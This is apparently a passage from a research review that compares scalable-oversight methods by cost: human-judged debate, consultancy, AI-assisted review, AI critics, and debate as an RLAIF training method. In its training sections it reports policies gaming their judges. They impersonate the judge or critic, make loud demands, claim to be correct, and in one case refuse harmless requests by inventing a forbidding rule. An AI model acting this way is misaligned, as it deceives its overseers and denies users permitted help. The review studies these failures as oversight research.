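Inference for the debate adds to the cost. To enforce the word limits, the researchers generated three candidates for each of 16 drafts per speech, or 288 candidates for six speeches. If each call read a story of 7,000 tokens, the input alone would be about two million tokens, or $2.66 at the September 2026 peak rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That brings the total to about $12, excluding the cost of output and of choosing between drafts. For one question about one story, debate may be somewhat cheaper than reading the story, at similar accuracy.

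That advantage disappears if the same person has several questions about the same text. Someone who reads a story in 30 minutes and answers four questions about it averages 7.5 minutes of reading per question, but would have to judge four debates separately. The experiments could not show this saving because no judge was allowed two questions about the same story. In the lease example, a tenant with one question might prefer a debate, but a letting agent who handles queries about the lease every week should read the lease itself.

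Fixed costs matter too. Only 953 of the 6,476 verdicts came from the main test. The rest came from training judges, refining the protocol and running side experiments. At an average of 9.3 minutes each, they took more than 850 hours, worth about $51,000 at $60 an hour. Much of this was research that a team adopting a finished protocol would not have to repeat. But the team would still have to train and select judges, and the 88% accuracy comes from people who had been through that process. The Prolific participants judged once each, so their results are a better guide to how untrained judges perform.

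Elapsed time is harder to estimate. In the experiment with human debaters, participants logged in to take their turns when they could, and the project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. Model debaters remove most of that delay, but judges who ask questions still have to wait for each round.

Together, these experiments support the claim that debate can beat assigned consultancy when judges read roughly the same amount. They do not show that debate is the most efficient way to reach a given accuracy, because none of them tested judges who spent the same amount of time searching the web or talking freely with an AI assistant. The two experiments that gave unaided judges the text and equal time found no benefit from debate.

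### What each study held equal

| Study | Judges, time and pay | What debate judges could see | Rival | Result, debate against rival | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowd workers; 90 seconds; about $16.40 an hour | Story, quotations and arguments | Story, with or without quotations | No benefit from arguments | Access to the story, time limit, pay |
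| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers; up to 5 minutes per verdict; bonuses up to 60 cents | Story, quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | Story and quotations | 72.2% against 74.8% | Access to the story, quotations, time limit, bonuses |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers; no time limit; hourly pay | Arguments and quotations | Assigned consultancy | 84% against 74% | Text allowance per round |
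| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges; about 9.3 minutes per verdict | Arguments and quotations | Assigned consultancy; no transcript | 88% against 78% and 60% | Word limit and rounds, for consultancy only |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with differing prior beliefs | Arguments about contested claims | Consultancy | Debate better | Types of judge |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 Prolific participants; one session each | Arguments about little-known facts | Assigned consultancy | 57.6% against 48.8%, from 41.3% and 51.3% | Number of rounds |

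## People reviewing with an AI assistant

The trials with human debate judges did not test assisted review, in which a person checks an answer while asking a chatbot about it. Most reviewers would try this method first, and it needs no debaters, fixed rounds or special training. To justify the extra setup, debate has to be more accurate than assisted review for the same money, or as accurate for less.

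Assisted review can also be compared with simpler baselines. Comparing it with the person alone and the model alone shows what the AI and the person each add. The model's accuracy is also the score of a reviewer who accepts all its answers. A third baseline is selective deference, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. This takes very little time and can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even though nobody checks the model's answers.

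Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and the model is right with probability *m* on every question, whether or not the person knows the answer. Selective deference is then right with probability

$$A = k + (1-k)m$$

The pair outscores the model alone by *k*(1 − *m*), where *k* is the share of answers the person knows and *m* is the model's accuracy. If the person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the pair scores 76%, 16 points above the model. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the lead shrinks to two points. It disappears if the model correctly answers every question the person can answer.

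### People who talked with a model in 2022

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered four-option questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, for which people had five minutes per question. The last row of the table applies the formula above to the scores for the person alone and for the model's single answer, and is not a result from the experiment.

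| Method | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, one answer | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person talking with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Selective deference, calculated | 75.6% | 72.0% |

People who talked with the model scored at least about ten points higher than both baselines on each dataset. This was encouraging at the time because the participants had only a chat window and some advice.

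The calculated row makes the MMLU result look less impressive. Someone who knows 42.9% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 57.2%. If that person accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, the score would rise to 75.6%, almost exactly what the real participants achieved. The calculation overstates the benefit of deferring, because questions that people find easy are probably easy for the model too. Still, it shows that people can gain this much without catching any of the model's mistakes.

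Recchia and colleagues reached a similar view from the transcripts. They suggest that people often answered what they knew and deferred to the assistant otherwise, and that this probably contributed to the gain. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people would also talk for longer about hard questions if they were cross-examining the model properly.

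On QuALITY, the study found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. The calculated score is about five points too low. Few participants could have known the answer to a question about a story they had no time to read, but some checked the model by asking it for a quotation and then looking for it in the text.

The QuALITY comparison also gave people the same five minutes with and without the model. The MMLU comparison had no time limit, and people working alone could not search the web, so some of the gain there may come from extra time or from having any reference source.

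Bowman and colleagues also combined the verdicts of four assisted people, weighted by confidence, and reached 86.0% on QuALITY. Four people with five minutes each use up to 20 minutes of labour, which is enough for one person to read many of the stories in full. One reader given the same total time would therefore have been a fair baseline. Bowman and colleagues cite a published accuracy of 93.5% for teams of people with no time limit.

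### When the model is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-option questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In both experiments the model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when asked directly. They gave a first guess, talked with the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both options. Participants spent about seven minutes per question and could not use the web.

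Their first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the conversations, the people who had seen no arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. Those who had seen arguments for both sides were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Accuracy after the conversations was 71% across both groups.

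That average doesn't show how often participants' checking helped or hurt. Recchia and colleagues found 72 cases in which a participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong. Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, so people corrected 72 of its 192 errors, or 37.5%. An overall score of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, or 18%. At those rates, the conversations would be more accurate than simply accepting the model's original answers only if the model were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

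In 20 of the 72 successes, the reviewer contributed little because the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. Oversight needs these skills, but a model that lied consistently would leave fewer contradictions to find.

The arguments for both sides did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. This finding was exploratory, but it resembles Kenton and colleagues' result for open debate with model judges.

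The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, and paid them $17.50 a question. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without other AI systems. Half also received research guidance, which was six questions from GPT-4 that might expose a mistake in its answer.

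| Method | Accuracy | Research time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% | None |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% | About 20 minutes |
| GPT-4's answer, guidance and online research | 73% | About 20 minutes |
| Online research alone (ten people) | 73% | About 20 minutes |

The guidance made no significant difference. The far more striking result is that people paid to research for 20 minutes were no more accurate than if they had accepted GPT-4's answer, which costs a few cents. After their research, people were more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it and took that as support.

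The guidance was also rather poor. Domain experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on questions it had got wrong would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Better guidance might have helped, so the result counts against this form of assistance but not against every way of directing a reviewer's research.

The ten people who worked without AI were a separate group outside the random assignment, so their average is only a rough guide. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. One would expect this if seeing the model's answer moves everyone's accuracy towards the model's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. A team with a few excellent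 reviewers might get better results by letting them finish before showing them the AI's answer.

An experimenter can measure selective deference with almost no extra effort by asking reviewers for an answer and a confidence level before they see the assistant, as Recchia and colleagues did. The score uses the reviewer's first answer where confidence is high and the model's answer elsewhere. Assisted review has to beat that score to show that talking to the assistant was worthwhile.

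### Assistants that point out flaws

An assistant can also criticise the work under review without offering its own answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of stories and articles. People had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half the time they also saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had planted to mislead the reader.

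People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. Assisted people wrote more criticisms overall, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and false alarms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, calculated from the same figures.

Saunders and colleagues set no time limit, but they report that assistance did not appreciably change how long people took, apart from the extra time needed to write down more criticisms. The comparison with unassisted people is therefore reasonably fair. However, the study has no model-only baseline. People edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so using all eight critiques without human review might have exposed many of the same flaws, with more false alarms.

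The same paper compares ways for the model to improve its own summaries using roughly equal computation. Choosing the best of several critiques and revising the summary based on it was about as good as choosing the best of eight new summaries. Revising several times without a critique and keeping the best version may have been better still.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did report results for the model alone in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

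The person's contribution was therefore to remove false alarms, and its value depends on how much time a false alarm would otherwise take up. If a programmer needs half an hour to discover that a reported bug is imaginary, a reviewer who can dismiss it in five minutes is well worth paying, but if an automatic test can dismiss it in seconds, the critic alone is better value. Counting only the bugs found would miss this difference, so an equal-budget trial of critics should also record false alarms and the minutes spent on them.

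### When a person and an AI do better together

The best-known summary of work on human-AI teams is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). According to Recchia and colleagues, it found that teams did significantly worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams tended to be less accurate at making decisions but better at creating content. They usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but outperformed both when the person was better.

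The experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, so most involved AI systems much weaker than today's, and those from 2022 and 2023 no longer showed a clear average loss. But it is still a concern for oversight that the result depends on who is stronger, since the AI will be stronger in most of the cases that matter. Comparing a team only with the unaided person would hide this problem, because the team can do much better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

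One response is to look for questions that people still answer better than AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues did this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, which calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". The task was to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with it.

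The AI rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people from Prolific and 80.6% for a majority vote among several of them. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human majority's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

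Jain and colleagues then showed people the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. The human majority was now right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. Accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%, so the people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

It also saved labour compared with having people rate everything. The published rates of work give a rough estimate of the saving, counting only the ratings used in the analysis. Unaided people made about 25 ratings an hour and each sentence received 5.5 ratings, which is about 13 minutes of work per sentence. With the evidence, people made about 15 ratings an hour on the less certain sentences, each of which received 6.4 ratings. That is about 26 minutes per uncertain sentence, or 3.8 minutes per sentence averaged over the whole set. At $60 an hour, the human work adds $3.80 per sentence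 to the cost of the AI alone and removes 3.6 errors per hundred sentences, so it pays for itself if a wrong rating costs more than about $105.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new material. As in the clinical audit study, the benefit also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors. A model that was confidently wrong, or that concealed its uncertainty, would fail to pass on the sentences that people most needed to see.

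### Evidence, verdicts and debate

Jain and colleagues assigned separate groups of people to ten conditions, one without help and nine with different assistant displays. Only one display significantly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences. People who saw search results with quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unassisted reviewers when the AI was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on those the AI had judged wrongly. Google DeepMind's broader safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned of the same danger, that a reviewer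 who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer, which removes the point of having a reviewer.

Another group saw two full analyses of each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. This is a one-round debate, so the experiment directly compares debate with assisted review using human judges, which is rare. People who saw only search results and quotations were significantly more accurate than people who saw the debate (p = 0.003). The debate did not help people when the AI was right, though it also avoided misleading them when the AI was wrong.

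The debate was not a strong one, because Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides. It was also twice as long as the next longest display, which may have led some people to ignore it. A shorter debate between better debaters might do well. Even so, the result adds to the evidence from the reading experiments that debate should be tested against a page of quotations.

### Practice as a rival to assistance

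The raters also improved with practice. In a later round of the same project, people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

The people who reached 91.3% could have taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round, so some of the two-point difference is probably due to practice. In the later round, splitting the sentences by confidence gave 90.3% without any benefit from assistance.

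Practice raised individual accuracy by 7.6 points over the whole set, and in the randomised comparison quotations raised it by 4.0 points on the uncertain sentences. These figures come from different sets of sentences, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they are some reason to consider paying for reviewer training before building an assistant. A trial with only new reviewers may show a gain from the assistant that would vanish after a few weeks. To check for this, the experimenter has to give the unaided reviewers as much practice as the assisted ones and report the results over time.

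### Faster reviewers who agree more

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) measured how much time an AI assistant saved in a small experiment. Eighteen people marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them, for example as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five on which a model had already marked suggested events, which they could edit.

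With the suggestions, the average time per video fell from 190 to 146 seconds, a reduction of 23% (95% confidence interval: 12% to 33%). At $60 an hour, that saves 73 cents per video. Of the participants, 72% were faster with the suggestions than without them.

People who saw suggestions also agreed more with one another. Average agreement between pairs rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the change was in where people marked the start and end of events. The variety of labels hardly changed, and people accepted only 24% of the suggested events without editing them. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly helped people divide up the video, though the experiment was too small to rule out a subtler influence on their judgement.

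There was no answer key, so nobody knows whether the faster labels were better or worse. Greater agreement is a poor substitute for measured accuracy, and it can make a panel less reliable, as it did in the group discussions between models. Suppose the errors of unaided reviewers have an average correlation of 0.2, and an assistant raises it to 0.3. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of model judges, five unaided reviewers are equivalent to 2.8 independent votes. Six assisted reviewers could finish in the same total time, but they would be equivalent to only 2.4. The time saved would not make up for the lost independence unless the assistant also made each reviewer more accurate.

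### Trying the model first

In a common form of assisted review for longer work, a person lets the model attempt the task, checks the result, and does the task themselves if the result is not good enough. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) worked out in *GDPval* when this saves time, using 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Doing a task took experts an average of 404 minutes and cost $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

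Let *H* be the time the expert needs to do the task, *R* the time to review one attempt, *M* the time the model takes, and *w* the chance that an attempt is good enough. If the expert lets the model try up to *n* times before taking over, the expected time is

$$T_n = (M+R)\,\frac{1-(1-w)^n}{w} + (1-w)^n H$$

The fraction is the expected number of attempts, and the last term is the chance that every attempt fails, multiplied by the time the expert then needs. Replacing each time in the formula with a price gives the cost. The table shows the time and cost of doing the task unaided divided by those of trying the model first, so a figure below 1 means that trying the model first took longer or cost more.

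| Model | Attempts good enough | Time, one try | Time, unlimited tries | Cost, one try | Cost, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts, but using it once made the whole process only 1.12 times faster, because people spent almost all the remaining time. However many tries the expert allows, trying the model saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is 28% for GPT-5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer one would succeed more often, but even a model that never failed would make the process at most about 3.6 times faster unless reviews became shorter.

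Patwardhan and colleagues discuss some of the assumptions behind the formula. They counted an attempt as good enough if graders preferred it to an expert's work, which is a high standard. They also assumed that each new attempt has the same chance of success. They think this is too harsh on the model, since an expert would improve the instructions after a failure and review the next attempt faster.

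The published figures for retrying until GPT-5 succeeds can also overstate the benefit, because they use the average success rate even though tasks differ. If GPT-5 succeeded 70% of the time on half the tasks and 8% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but retrying until it succeeded would take about 790 minutes per task instead of the 291 minutes that the average implies. That is nearly twice as long as working unaided. A sensible expert would give up after one or two failures, so the figures for one try are the safer guide.

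For oversight, the most important assumption is that the reviewer always recognises inadequate work. Suppose the reviewer accepts every good attempt but also accepts 20% of the bad ones. With one try of GPT-5, the average time falls from 360 to 311 minutes, so the process looks more efficient, but 12% of the finished work is inadequate. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. With this reviewer, roughly one finished task in 270 would contain a catastrophic error, and the formula doesn't account for the harm.

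The 109 minutes therefore can't be used to estimate how long reliable review takes. Patwardhan and colleagues took that figure from the time graders spent on their first look at a task, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time. A trial has to measure both how long reviewers take and how many bad attempts they accept, since a reviewer can always save time by checking less.

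## Comparisons made during training

When a developer uses a protocol to train a model, the verdicts serve only as rewards, and the result that matters is the quality of the model's answers after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe their team's work at Google DeepMind in the post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Once training is over, they keep only the first debater's opening answer, so debate adds only to the fixed costs, *F*.

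Suppose debate adds $100,000 to training costs and prevents 2.1 errors per hundred answers, roughly its advantage in the experiment described below. If each error costs $5, debate saves 10.5 cents per answer, and the developer recovers the money after about 950,000 answers.

### What a training run uses

In reinforcement learning, the model in training, called the policy, answers a batch of questions several times each. Every answer receives a reward, and the policy shifts towards the answers with higher rewards. One such round is a step, and a run of *S* steps costs roughly

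$$C = S\,(n_p c_p + n_j c_j + u) + L\,c_L$$

In each step, the policy writes *nₚ* responses at a cost of *cₚ* each, the judge runs *nⱼ* times at *cⱼ* each, and updating the policy costs *u*. The developer needs *L* labelled answers to monitor the run, and each costs *c<sub>L</sub>*.

Running the judge can take as much compute as training the policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run a judge that reasons before scoring. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. When the judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

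Human judges would be far more expensive. With 64 questions per step, eight answers to each and one minute per verdict, a step takes 512 minutes of judging. At $60 an hour, 1,200 steps would cost $614,400. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results while a model gives the verdicts.

Developers need labelled answers to detect reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the judge during training. With standard statistical settings, reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 73% to 68% takes about 1,300 labelled answers from each of two checkpoints (saved versions of the policy). In mathematics, one answer key can be used to mark every checkpoint, but in open-ended work people have to assess new answers each time, which costs $13,000 per checkpoint at ten minutes an answer. A protocol that prevents the fall saves this money,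 but a comparison of each method's best checkpoint leaves out the saving.

### Debate against a single player

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of debate as a training method. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out competition-style mathematics questions itself. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

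In the baseline, the policy plays Alice, who writes a solution. The judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct, and her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, the same policy also plays Bob, who criticises the solution before the judge votes. Bob's reward is the share of votes against Alice. A third method rewards Alice for matching the true answer, which gives an approximate ceiling.

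The baseline is essentially the trained open consultancy that Roger had proposed as the proper comparison for debate, since Alice chooses her own answer and learns from the judge's reactions.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

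Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its published interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The lead of 2.1 points does not depend on the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

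The results after the peak are more important. The baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to find each run's peak. This helps the baseline, because a developer without labels would probably train past the peak. The difference would be larger than 2.1 points at the end of training.

The baseline policy had learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Khan had warned of something close to this in his reply to Roger.

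### What was unequal

To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of four, so each step changed the policy less. About half of each batch trained Bob instead of Alice, and debate needed more steps to reach its peak.

To train Alice on a question, the policy writes several solutions and one critique of each. To train Bob, it writes one solution and several critiques. The table shows the work per question, taking "several" to mean eight for illustration.

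| Per question | Baseline | Debate, training Alice | Debate, training Bob | Debate, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions written | 8 | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Critiques written | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Judge calls | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Solutions that train Alice | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

For each solution that trains Alice, debate uses twice as many judge calls as the baseline and about three times as many policy responses. If the lower learning rate also meant four times as many steps, the whole run would take four times as many judge calls and 6.25 times as many policy responses. Sharing one model between Alice and Bob at least avoids doubling the memory, as two separate models would.

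Giving the baseline the same number of extra steps would not help, since its accuracy was already falling. The learning rate is a more serious problem, because a policy that learns slowly may also take longer to start hacking. If everything in the baseline happened four times more slowly, impersonation would not reach 90% of solutions until 120% of the original run length, and a debate run of the original length would have ended by then.

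There is some evidence against this explanation. Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through the run, and matches between earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob suggest that both had largely stopped improving by then. A delay alone would also not raise peak accuracy, although a lower learning rate might. The simplest check would be to run the baseline at the lower learning rate.

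### Whether a better judge would do as well

The computation used for Bob could have gone towards a better judge, such as a frozen copy of the starting policy (the model Bob starts from) or the existing judge with better instructions. The baseline judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language but did not mention impersonation, which a simple rule could probably have caught.

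Changing the judge's instructions can change scores substantially. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earned high scores by claiming to be correct. When the judge had to disregard such claims and quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But the judge was regrading finished responses, so the policy had no chance to adapt to the new instructions.

Policies do adapt to the judge they are trained against. Liu and colleagues trained judges of several sizes to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the true standard. Among judges that scored without reasoning, larger ones delayed reward hacking and raised the policy's peak score from gpt-oss-120b, but that score still eventually declined. Giving a judge detailed marking criteria did not prevent the decline either. Judges that reasoned first produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly,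 but one of these policies was refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them, and praising its own refusal. Even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to target this trick, gpt-oss-120b failed to detect it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar limit with much smaller models on school mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 61% accuracy. After 150 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 43% with a judge of its own size but was still 61% with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Training with the stronger judge produced no detectable gain, while training on true answers added 5.4 points.

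Developers can also restrain the policy more cheaply. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that steers training away from policies for which small changes would sharply alter the reward. With this method, a weaker judge gave the same result as a stronger judge without it. However, the judges could see the true answer, which a developer would not have on the tasks that need oversight.

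Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to help the baseline. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the ordinary one. Both runs used the same number of judgments, which makes this comparison a useful control. In the second, Alice had to write short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and made it decline faster. Neither alternative used a stronger judge or the extra computation that debate required.

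These results make it unlikely that a better judge alone would keep accuracy stable indefinitely. A better judge might still close a 2.1-point gap at peak accuracy, and a developer who can afford labels could stop training at that point.

### Critics that learn, and limits on what they write

If a frozen critic worked as well as a trained one, developers would not need to use half of each batch to train Bob. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that debates with frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and neither did debates that allowed draws. They conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

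*RLAC* (2025) supports this conclusion in a different setting. A critic names one likely error in a model's output, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program, and an external check determines whether the error is real. With a fixed critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed real errors in programs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the model learned to evade the critic's usual tests. With a trained critic, the share stayed above 39%. The final programs passed 93.3% of tasks with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one.

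*RLAC* also counts the external checks used in training. For eight-sentence biographies, training with the critic took 76,800 checks, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every fact, and the factual score was slightly higher (0.889 against 0.867). The count leaves out the computation for writing critiques and training the critic. The external check is also much harder to fool than a weak judge, so this is better evidence that critics reduce the number of checks needed than that debate protects a judge.

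A trained critic can fool the judge as well. When Bob's visible critiques had no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but may have left Bob too little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, he used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice.

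Finding the right limits takes trial runs, which should be counted in debate's fixed costs. A developer can see without labels that Bob is winning every debate, but needs labels to know whether a particular limit keeps Alice accurate. Debate may therefore need fewer labels for choosing when to stop, but use some of the labels it saves to tune the limits.

An extra turn can partly replace a better judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal from Alice then brought accuracy close to that of a two-turn debate with the ordinary judge. The rebuttal did not help when the judge was the ordinary one. In the baseline, the ordinary judge initially wrote about 3,000 words per vote, or 24,000 for eight votes, while eight votes from the weakened judge take fewer than 400. The rebuttal might add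 fewer words than the weakened judge saves, depending on how long Alice reasons before writing it.

### Rising accuracy with a worsening judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues used an easier question set, on which the policy was already near its maximum before training, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy questions cannot fully explain the critic's behaviour, because Bob also exploited the judge on harder questions when his critiques had no word limit.

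A policy can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The critic then makes the judge stricter, so that it accepts only 40% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, but a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so the policy's incentive to produce correct solutions is unchanged.

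Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed their score to capture this difference between accuracy and incentive. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth and is 0 for random guessing. In this example, the coefficient falls only from 0.33 to 0.25.

### Training debaters with assigned answers

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which introduced double consultancy, trained debaters in an older format. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to argue for assigned answers to questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training a consultant brought no clear improvement.

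To strengthen the baseline, the researchers first retrained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, partly because it had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They also added double consultancy and ensembled consultancy, which averages the judge's separate verdicts on consultants, one for each answer.

| Method | Judge accuracy, averaged over checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Single assigned consultancy | 68% |
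| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate leads the usual baseline by nine points but leads double consultancy by only two. One-turn debates were as accurate as two-turn debates, so rebuttals again seem to have added little.

Models may still have needed an opponent during training to learn to use evidence. Debaters used 96% more quoted words after training, while consultants used 70% fewer, though the consultants' figures varied a lot. But all three forms of consultancy used a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. Nobody trained consultants on verdicts that compared both sides, which might also have taught them to use evidence, without requiring rebuttals.

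### The missing equal-compute run

No published experiment compares debate training with single-player training that uses the same total computation. Such an experiment would count the computation used for the policy's responses, the judge's calls and the policy updates. The single-player baseline would use Bob's share of the computation for a stronger judge or for longer reasoning by the existing one. At least one arm would use debate's lower learning rate, and the team would need to tune the baseline judge's prompt as carefully as Bob's word limits.

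Researchers should score each method twice, once at the best checkpoint they can find with a fixed budget of labels and once at the last training step. If the single player matched debate only on the first score, the choice between them would depend on whether the labels cost less than debate's extra computation.

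## Planning an equal-budget trial

Suppose a software company wants to know whether trained non-experts catch more faults in AI-written code with debate than with three simpler methods, when each method has a budget of $20 per program. The simpler methods are unaided review, assisted review, and best-of-N sampling followed by a short human check. A real trial would involve the same choices as this invented example, in roughly the same order.

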